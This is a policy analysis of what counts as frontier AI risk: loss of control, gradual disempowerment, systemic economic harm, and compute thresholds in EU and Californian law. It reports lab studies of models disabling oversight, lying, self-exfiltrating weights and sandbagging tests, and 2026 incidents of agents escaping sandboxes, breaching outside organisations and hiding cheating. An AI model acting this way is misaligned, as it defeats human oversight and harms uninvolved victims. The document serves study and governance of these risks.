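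Laboratory experiments have produced some of the behaviours involved in loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and that made false statements about what they had done when questioned. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to new servers. Some models scored lower on capability tests when told that high scores would restrict their deployment.

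These results are evidence about only parts of the hazard. An experimenter who tells a model to put success above everything else has supplied some of the motive, and the models typically failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers. To copy itself outside a laboratory, a model would have to rent computing power, and models could not reliably pass the identity checks. The Singapore Consensus nonetheless suggests tracking abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, which would give officials something to measure before a full loss of control.

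The case for counting handover as a frontier AI risk is weaker. The UK discussion paper's examples include recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, and neither requires a leading model. Handover is a frontier AI risk only to the extent that better models give organisations a reason to delegate more.

### The objections

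Nobody has yet seen a severe loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call the scenarios "hypothesised" and report that some experts consider them implausible because they think either that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The lack of a case is weak evidence about more capable future systems. But it leaves officials without a record to learn from, whereas those who deal with fraud or cybercrime have thousands of cases.

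No one can give a usable probability for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". An unknown likelihood is enough to make something a frontier risk in the World Economic Forum's older sense, so loss of control fits both meanings of the term. The missing probability is a more serious problem for a finance ministry, because an official could justify almost any level of spending on prevention, including almost none, by choosing a suitable number.

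According to the UK discussion paper, critics also argue that the subject takes attention from people whom AI already harms. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh place loss of control among catastrophic and existential risks, whose trigger conditions they consider poorly understood. They consider misuse, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing. But they don't propose dropping loss of control, and their call for testing before deployment applies to it.

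Neither document measures whether one concern displaces the other. Some work would help with both. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Such arrangements would be useful whether the next incident is a fraud or an escaped agent. Other work addresses only one concern, such as research on shutdown resistance, which doesn't help a family whose benefits an automated system has wrongly stopped.

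### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the two sides argued mainly about laboratory behaviour and forecasts. In July, OpenAI agents being tested escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 steps that the agents took over five days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also played a part in a May incident at RubyGems, a software repository.

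Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). By late September, Anthropic had reported four such cases.

On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the speakers. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told ambassadors the agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are marketing, but said independent experts had validated the findings.

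The incidents also made some of the expert evidence seem outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI agents could not sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. Five days of activity by a group of agents is still far from surviving a determined attempt to shut them down, but it is more than a reader of the February text would have expected.

Bengio considers the events a small-scale instance of the danger itself. Agents took unauthorised actions, the victims had no part in the tests, and this happened at two competing companies.

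The incidents can also be read as failures of testing. The companies were testing their models' ability to attack computers, and the barriers around the tests failed. Anadolu Agency described Anthropic's evaluations as misconfigured. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. On this reading, the companies gave agents a strong incentive to score well in a badly sealed environment, and the remedy is a better sandbox.

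The choice between the readings depends partly on what each model could infer about its surroundings. If a model's instructions implied that every machine within reach was part of the exercise, its entry into a real company's network mainly shows that somebody left a connection open. If the model had to break out first, poor configuration explains why it succeeded but not why it tried. The July agents did break out, so poor configuration explains at most part of the Hugging Face case. The Anthropic cases may be different, because Stanciuc writes only that the models "reached" outside systems.

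The July break-in probably doesn't meet the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, because the recorded activity ended within days. It fits the EU wording more easily, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its own agents during those days.

### Control as a matter of degree

Engineers who work on dangerous systems have long used "loss of control" in a broader sense. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies these engineers' methods to AI, using STAMP, a model of how accidents happen, and STPA, its procedure for finding hazards.

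The method represents a system as a loop. A controller, such as an employee, sends commands to a process that contains the AI system and receives feedback through sensors, such as activity logs. The controller chooses commands based on a mental picture of how the process behaves. The system is safe while it stays within set limits, and people have lost control when it goes outside them.

The analyst then looks for commands that could lead to harm. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give an unnecessary one, give one at the wrong time, or continue one for too long or end it too soon. Timing is particularly difficult with AI. If the retailer's manager reads the refund log every Friday, an agent that goes wrong on Monday can make thousands of payments before anyone sends the command to stop.

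Control usually weakens well before it fails. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that organisations become complacent after a period without accidents and that controllers' understanding of the system goes out of date. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several at once. Barrett and colleagues still treat the final loss of control as an event, but control can be stronger or weaker beforehand, and regular audits can detect its decline.

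They also repeat Leveson's warning against fixing only the event that set off an accident. The warning weakens the contrast between the two readings of the 2026 incidents, because a misconfigured test is one way people lose control. A company that closed the one open connection and resumed testing would not have learned why nobody had checked it.

The drawback of this approach is its breadth, since it counts an agent that pays out €101 against a limit of €100 as having caused a loss of control. A government that used this definition for frontier AI risk would need to add a severity threshold and decide whose losses count. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies similar methods to AI developers, defines losses from the standpoint of the companies and their executives, whereas a regulator would want to begin with harm to the public. The paper's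 list of losses includes revenue and reputation as well as human control over the company's code.

Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple loop with a human controller and left out interactions between multiple agents. This gap is significant because in July, by METR's count, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also left open whether the method would work for AI systems far more capable than people.

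### Gradual disempowerment

A controller may know that a system should be switched off and still leave it running. Barrett and colleagues give several reasons, including lost revenue and essential services that have come to depend on the system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this idea of dependence to whole societies, arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power.

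They argue that institutions serve people because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, which gives ordinary people some leverage. If AI systems take over most of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to look after them. Elections and laws might still protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the state to change too, because a government that gets most of its revenue from AI depends less on its citizens' work.

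Competition could make the process hard to stop. A haulage company that returned to human dispatchers might lose customers to rivals that kept their AI systems, so each company could keep its system even if all of them would prefer to go back. In 2023, the UK discussion paper warned that the cost of restoring human control would rise as production came to depend on AI, and that many people might see this happening and still find it difficult to stop.

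This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. The process also fits the existing definitions badly. The EU code refers to the ability to shut down "a model", but there might be no single model whose shutdown would restore people's influence. An incident-reporting system could miss the change because every AI system involved might be working as intended.

In its early stages, gradual disempowerment would be hard to distinguish from ordinary automation. For example, a company might buy an AI system, close a department and lower its prices. A labour ministry would record the lost jobs, but no ministry routinely tracks whether a company could still manage without its AI system after losing the staff who knew how to do the work themselves.

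## Whether systemic economic harm belongs in the category

Discussions of AI's danger to the economy often combine four harms: mass job loss, linked failures in finance, dependence on a few suppliers, and concentration of power. Each could damage a whole economy, not just single victims. But they work differently, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others, so an official could reasonably treat one as a frontier AI risk and leave another out.

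### Mass job loss

Suppose a translation agency employs ten people who each translate 100 documents a month, and an AI model raises that to 125. If customers still order 1,000 documents, eight people can do the work. If the agency cuts its prices and orders rise to 1,250, it still needs all ten. The effect on employment therefore depends on how much more customers buy, as well as on what the model can do.

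An agency that needs fewer people will often stop hiring before it dismisses anybody, which mainly hurts people looking for a first job. Job losses would damage the whole economy only if many industries cut jobs faster than others created them. People without wages would spend less, companies with no connection to AI would lose sales, and governments would collect less tax while paying more in benefits.

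In South Korea, the Bank of Korea found that people aged 15 to 29 held 285,000 fewer jobs in June 2026 than in June 2022. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *94% of job losses among young people over past 4 years*, industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline. Youth employment fell by 31.4% in information services and by 16.6% in computer programming and related work.

The 94% in the headline is not an estimate of AI's effect. People in their 50s gained 230,000 jobs over the same period, and 75% of those were also in highly exposed industries. These industries probably make up a large part of the economy, so they would account for much of any change in employment. Comparing age groups within the same industries is more informative, because a general slump would have hurt older workers too.

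The bank also found sharper declines where companies used AI to automate tasks than where they used it to support workers. Its unemployment figures are less alarming than the newspaper's description of a sharp rise among highly educated young people. The average rate for young four-year graduates has been 7% since November 2022, down from 8.2% before. The rate for those with less education fell further, from 8% to 5.4%, so graduates lost ground only relative to that group.

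The Bank of Korea cautioned that AI alone could not explain the fall in youth employment. Other possible causes include changes in industry after the pandemic, remote work and a preference for experienced staff. The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) adds population decline, which would reduce the number of young workers even if the share of young people with jobs stayed the same. Jun (2026), in *Chip-led growth, AI erode youth job quality*, reports that in October the bank also blamed semiconductor-led growth, which creates few regular jobs, and inflexible employment rules.

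Korea JoongAng Daily's *Despite initial fears, AI drives job growth* describes another Bank of Korea report, which found that employment in occupations highly exposed to generative AI grew by 247,000 in three years but fell among people in their 20s. The two reports are compatible, since older workers' gains can outweigh younger workers' losses.

American payroll records show a similar split by age. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company, for November 2022 to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19% relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the paper's headline figure. The gap comes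 mainly from reduced hiring, and does not mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. It finds no evidence of widespread displacement.

Critics doubt that AI caused even the gap among the young. According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19%, and that it remains when they leave out technology companies. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller one. The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal. SIEPR, an economic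 policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects in the United States and Britain "beginning in 2022". Because ChatGPT appeared only that November, effects that began so early are better evidence that the pattern exists than that AI caused it.

Entry-level hiring does seem to be changing in both countries, which is a serious problem for the people affected but far from mass job loss.

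### Linked failures in finance

Three banks must each pay €100 million to the next bank in a chain on the same day, and each keeps €30 million in reserve. An attack stops the first bank from sending its payment. The second bank was counting on that money and is now €70 million short. If it cannot borrow the difference, it has to delay its own payment or sell bonds quickly at a low price. A delay leaves the third bank short as well, and a sale can push down the value of bonds that other banks hold.

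AI could start such a chain through a cyberattack on shared technology. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (May 2026) warns that attackers can find and exploit a flaw faster than companies can repair it. If many banks run the same software, they become vulnerable at the same time. The IMF says the danger is limited because the most capable models are not yet widely available and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source code, but it expects both limits to weaken quickly.

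A longer IMF note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), identifies the speed and scale of attacks, rather than new types of attack, as the main danger. It cites a security company's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other parts of a network, 65% less than a year earlier. That figure covers all kinds of intrusion, so it does not show how much AI contributed.

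BIS, which supports central banks, puts more emphasis on the newest models. The BIS paper *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026) calls frontier models "a game changer" because, unlike earlier ones, they can find serious flaws and develop ways to exploit them autonomously. Yong adds that defenders can use the same abilities.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that in August 2026 he told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he also called on companies to prepare for disruption that affects several of them at once.

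These statements are warnings, not accounts of a crisis that AI has already caused. They still matter because the institutions that issued them are mainly concerned with banks and have no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate what the models can do.

AI could also cause linked failures without an attack. If many investment funds use the same model to decide when to sell, they may all sell on the same news and turn a small fall in prices into a large one. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) finds "little empirical evidence" so far that such correlations affect markets, and explains that authorities have no direct measure of how models interact. It cites a working paper that found associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volumes, price swings and the cost of trading. These associations suggest that some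 investors rely on the same service, but not that their reliance makes markets unstable.

A fall in AI companies' share prices is a separate problem. The FSB (2026) warned in August that optimism about AI, high valuations and borrowing could together worsen a market correction. In October the IMF also named a reversal of the AI boom as a threat, according to the Japanese news site AFPBB News (2026). Such a crash could do great damage, but it might happen because models turned out less capable than investors had hoped, and it would then fit poorly in a category defined by harm from high capability.

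### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few banks could afford to develop a leading model or hire the people to do it. The FSB observes that they must often choose between an outside supplier's model and no generative AI. Once a bank has built its procedures around a model, switching is expensive, so the supplier can raise its prices or change its terms. If the supplier's service fails, all its customers are affected at once.

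The FSB divides the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. It considers the market for specialised chips the most concentrated. Large technology companies also operate in several layers, so a bank that buys two models as a precaution may find that both run on the same company's cloud.

The best public figures come from surveys of British financial companies by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the FSB summarises:

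| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI uses that outside suppliers implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Top three model suppliers' share of all the suppliers that companies named | 18% | 44% |
| Top three cloud suppliers' share of cloud usage | Not given | About three-quarters |
| Share of outside suppliers' AI uses that companies rated highly material | Not given | About 16% |

Dependence on AI is growing quickly, but mostly in work that companies do not consider highly important. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) found limited use of generative AI in critical functions as of October 2025. These findings are already old for a technology that changes so quickly, and the companies themselves judged which work was important.

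Open-weight models could reduce the dependence, because a bank can run them on its own computers. The FSB also sees early but modest signs of more competition in chips. Supervisors still know little about how easily a bank could replace its supplier, and few try to assess it in depth.

Dependence on a supplier is a condition that can last for years without hurting anyone, but it makes other failures larger, including accidents unrelated to advanced capabilities.

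### Concentration of power

A supplier that every bank and ministry needs has influence beyond its market. It can threaten to withdraw a service, and officials who rely on its expertise may hesitate to regulate it. According to the FSB, an early lead can reinforce itself because more users produce more data, which improves the service and attracts still more users. AI could also help a government escape the usual limits on its power. A president who can use AI for surveillance and administration needs the cooperation of fewer officials and police officers. Ordinary people lose leverage in a similar way under gradual disempowerment, but in the cases described here, particular people or companies gain control.

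Yoshua Bengio has made this argument several times. In February 2026 he told Transformer that AI could help companies create or preserve monopolies and help politicians strengthen their hold on power against opponents, and that these problems get too little attention. In September he told the UN Security Council that concentration of power is one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

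By the same account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named only misuse and loss of control. He might have left out concentrated power because Anthropic is one of the companies that would hold it. He was also proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, and a treaty on concentrated power would be much harder to agree than a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, sided more with Bengio, saying the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended open-source tools as a remedy. His company hosts such tools, so he has a commercial interest too.

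António Guterres went further at the Bridgetown summit in November. dpa-AFX reports that he called the change "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. He also warned that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. The two statements are not fully consistent, because the second implies that two states are gaining power.

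Nobody has a good measure of companies' power over governments. Market shares show how many customers a company has, but not whether it could make a government change a law. The mechanism is plausible, and a few companies do dominate chips and cloud services, but Guterres's historical comparison is a political judgement that current data can't settle.

### The case for inclusion

Supporters of a wide category can point first to the scale of economic harm. The IMF describes AI-driven cyber risk as a potential shock to the whole economy, with interrupted payments, shortages of cash and forced sales of assets. A severe financial crisis can harm far more people than most cyberattacks do. But scale alone is not enough to make something a frontier risk, because an earthquake can also wreck an economy, and the current evidence on jobs and suppliers shows nothing on that scale. Supporters can reply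 that most lists include loss of control, even though nobody has seen a severe case of that either.

The harm may also grow with the models' capability. The evidence for this is strong for cyberattacks. The IMF reports that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when non-experts used it. The link is less clear for jobs. A model that could reliably complete a month's work would presumably threaten more than entry-level tasks, but existing studies cannot test this. Between 2022 and 2026 the models improved and many more people used them, so either change could have widened the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured.

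Another argument is that the harm can cross borders. The IMF warns that uneven oversight across countries could weaken a connected financial system, and that poorer countries may be more exposed because they have fewer resources for defence. Bailey wrote in his August letter that many countries lack arrangements for managing the deployment of advanced models. A small country can't set the terms on which a foreign company releases a model, even if its own banks depend on it.

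This argument is much weaker for jobs. Governments already manage unemployment benefits, training and employment law at home, and the Bank of Korea's proposed reforms are also domestic. A supporter might answer that a country will struggle to pay for those policies if the profits from automation go to companies abroad.

### The case against

The most direct objection to including systemic economic harm is that it comes from wide use, whereas frontier AI risk concerns the most capable models. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* measures exposure to AI mainly with ratings based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the divergence in hiring began long before the current models appeared. Withholding the newest model would not remove the older ones that companies already use for routine work. One reply is that officials can use the leading models to anticipate the effects of wider use. This justifies monitoring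 those models, but it doesn't make every later effect a frontier risk. The objection has little force when the economic harm comes from a cyberattack that only a leading model makes possible.

Opponents also point out that slow harms have no single moment at which a test or a shutdown would help. Before release, testers can check whether a model can break into a simulated bank, but they can't check how many graduates companies will decide not to hire over the next five years. By the time anyone knows, thousands of separate employers will have made that decision.

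Tests before release are not the only useful response to systemic economic harm. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate over time, and give employment as an example. Such monitoring is practical, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their main results every month. For finance, the IMF recommends cyber stress tests, in which banks work through a simulated attack. A wide category would therefore need several kinds of response, and an institute that specialises in testing models could provide only some of them.

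A further objection is that a new AI body could duplicate the work of existing labour ministries, competition authorities and financial supervisors, with less knowledge of banks or labour markets. Oezcan (2025), of the FSB's secretariat, told a seminar in Helsinki that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities AI could amplify, although gaps in the data require more work.

Whether an existing authority has power over the source of a harm matters more than whether such an authority exists. Police forces and public health agencies exist, and few people consider that a reason to drop catastrophic misuse from the category. Financial supervisors can give orders to a bank but often not to the company that developed the AI model the bank uses. The FSB notes that the surveys supervisors rely on generally do not include AI suppliers, and its own decisions are not binding.

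The last objection is that governments disagree on what counts as harm. The Bank of Korea recommends building new career paths in which young people work with AI, instead of preserving entry-level jobs as they are. Its governor, Shin Hyun-song, compared AI to the electrification of factories, which raised productivity only after owners reorganised their factories around it. A government that shares this view may regard some job losses as part of a useful change, while another may regard them as a policy failure. Governments disagree even more sharply about concentration of power, because a country may welcome the dominance of its own companies.

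This is a good reason not to put all four harms under one heading, but it does not justify excluding all of them, since nearly every government would want to avoid a week without working payments. An international list could start with harms of that kind and leave automation to national debate, much as the British government did at Bletchley.

### An attack on a payment system

A criminal gang uses a leading model to find an unknown flaw in the software behind a country's main payment system. Nobody could have found the flaw in time without the model. The gang stops the system for three days at the end of the month, when companies pay wages and buyers complete house purchases. Banks do not receive money they were expecting, and some cannot make their own payments.

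Payment systems have failed without any attacker. Adrian and colleagues cite an outage of the euro area's TARGET services in February 2025 and a technical problem with Britain's CHAPS system in 2023 as evidence that such disruption can spread into core financial markets.

The gang's attack is catastrophic misuse if a list sorts risks by cause, because people deliberately used a frontier model to do great damage. It is systemic economic harm if the list sorts by effect. Changing one fact at a time shows how far the two methods can diverge:

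| Event | Sorted by cause | Sorted by effect |
|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a frontier model to stop the payment system | Misuse | Systemic economic harm |
| An AI agent escapes from a test and stops the payment system without instructions | Loss of control, under the broader definitions | Systemic economic harm |
| A faulty update to an older model stops the payment system | Accident, and not a frontier AI risk | Systemic economic harm |
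| Companies gradually stop hiring graduates because AI does the work | Many separate business decisions | Systemic economic harm, if the losses are large enough |

A list with the headings "misuse", "loss of control" and "systemic economic harm" mixes the two methods, since the first two headings are causes and the third is an effect. The payment attack then belongs under two headings. A careless count would record it twice, and two offices might each assume the other was responsible for it.

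Removing the economic heading would take the decline in graduate hiring off the list, because it fits neither of the other headings. Attacks on banks would stay, because they would still count as misuse. The argument over whether to include economic harm is therefore mostly about gradual or accidental damage.

How officials classify the attack also affects who prepares for it. Officials who file it under misuse will probably ask the developer for stronger safeguards and a restricted release. Those who file it under economic harm are more likely to ask the payment operator for a backup system and the central bank for emergency lending. The country needs both kinds of preparation, because the IMF expects some attacks to succeed. In the August letter, Bailey asks authorities to support safe model releases and financial companies to be ready to recover. A government could get both by filing the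 attack under misuse and naming the finance ministry in the entry as jointly responsible.

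## How the category becomes thresholds and duties

A listed frontier AI risk, such as an attack on a payment system, leads to duties for developers only when a legislature or company decides which models the rule covers, what developers must test for, how much danger is too much, and what they must do when a model reaches that limit. Legislators in the EU and California used numerical thresholds to decide which models to cover and left most of the other decisions to developers.

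### Which models the rules cover

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. SB 53 calls a foundation model a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold.

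Engineers usually estimate the total with a short formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

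6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. A model trained on the same amount of text would pass the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion. A developer can calculate this before training starts.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) includes figures that show where four well-known models fall. The developers of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B reported the totals for those models, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the other two.

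| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above the Californian threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes | No |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, the model is not a frontier model under SB 53, although the legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems.

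The EU can also cover a model below its threshold. Article 51, as quoted by Prighter, covers any model shown by technical evaluation to have high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. California has no equivalent provision, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would remain outside SB 53 unless the legislature amended the law.

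According to the text on AGORA, most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

### Why the computation threshold is weakening, and why it survives

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if developers need large, monitored clusters of chips to train advanced models, and if any model they can train below the threshold is harmless. Distributed training, which splits the work among many small sites, threatens the first condition. A model trained this way would still exceed the legal limit, but regulators might not know it existed.

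The condition about harmlessness may stop holding as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rate cited in the UK discussion paper, a capability that takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold, in three years, and less soon afterwards. Developers can also improve an existing model with little extra computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward the total, but an extra 1% will rarely move a model over the threshold.

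Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the thresholds. A user can have a model reason for longer, or attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer, without changing its training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold, the threshold in a revoked American executive order (the same size as California's) and the emerging British approach do not address such use. It suggests that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in one design might need only 10<sup>24</sup> in another that uses more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but even a tenfold reduction would bring the training compute needed from California's threshold down to the EU's.

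Both laws also leave out specialised models, because they cover only general ones. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. A system trained only on chemical data would probably not qualify, even if it took a great deal of computation to train and its output was dangerous.

European officials have mostly worried that their threshold covers too many models. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. They warned, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure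 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it still had not committed to changing the threshold, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

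Raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would remove many ordinary models from the rules, but it would also make it easier for dangerous models trained with little compute to escape them. The drafting experts therefore suggested that the Commission also explore thresholds based on capability.

Training computation remains the measure largely because it is convenient. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, preferably before training, how simple the calculation is, and whether outsiders can check it. Training computation meets these criteria fairly well, whereas a capability test needs a finished model and a tester who knows how to get its best performance. Ansari considers the thresholds a useful first screen but inadequate on their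 own. This seems right, provided that officials can also add models that the screen misses.

### What developers must test for

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, made voluntary pledges at the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on "severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how the company chose them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

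The pledges don't list severe risks, so each company chose its own. The next day, a ministerial statement from 27 countries and the EU gave some examples, in text available in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry. They include help for non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals before the French summit.

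Neither Seoul text treats economic harm as a severe risk. The companies promised to prioritise research on "societal risks", which could include job loss, but set no threshold for it. The ministers mentioned retraining workers, but in a passage on innovation.

The EU's code of practice goes further. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties, and those duties apply whether or not a company signs. Every signatory must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

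- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, examines the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic. The code gives examples to draw on, including risks to "economic security" and from "concentration of power". A signatory therefore has to consider economic harm. It has to assess that harm fully only if it concludes that the risk meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, including the requirement that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

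This requirement gives developers a strong argument for leaving out job losses, because they can say that employers were already replacing junior staff with older models. An attack on payment systems is much harder to leave out, because it falls under the specified cyber risk whatever its economic effects.

The EU's threshold does not account for how people use a model, but the code partly corrects for this once the EU's rules cover the model. Signatories must test a model with the tools and supporting software they expect customers to use, and must draw out its abilities as skilfully as likely attackers would. The code also includes the computation available at the time of use among the things that can affect risk. It does not require any of these tests for a model that has not been classified as posing systemic risk.

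### How much danger is too much

A severity threshold sets an amount of harm, and the three in this table differ widely. The company figures come from the frameworks reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

| Source | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in lost or damaged property in one incident |
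| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure | More than $1 billion in damage from the same causes |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |

OpenAI's financial figure is at least a hundred times California's. If the company relied only on its own definition, it might not plan for an attack that killed 500 people. SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risk as the state defines it, so a company whose models pass California's threshold can't rely on a higher figure of its own.

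All three definitions use money to measure how bad an event is. Under OpenAI's definition, a cyberattack that cost $300 billion would be severe harm. Falling wages might add up to the same loss over ten years, but the company does not test for wage loss.

A threshold that specifies an amount of harm also needs to specify a probability. Two companies could both promise to keep the risk of an attack that kills 5,000 people "acceptable", even if one tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 (5 expected deaths a year) and the other 1 in 1,000,000 (0.005). Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

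Companies instead rely mainly on capability thresholds, because a tester can check what a model does but can't observe the yearly chance of a disaster. OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical", and GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. CB-2 is the expert-level threshold, and Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it.

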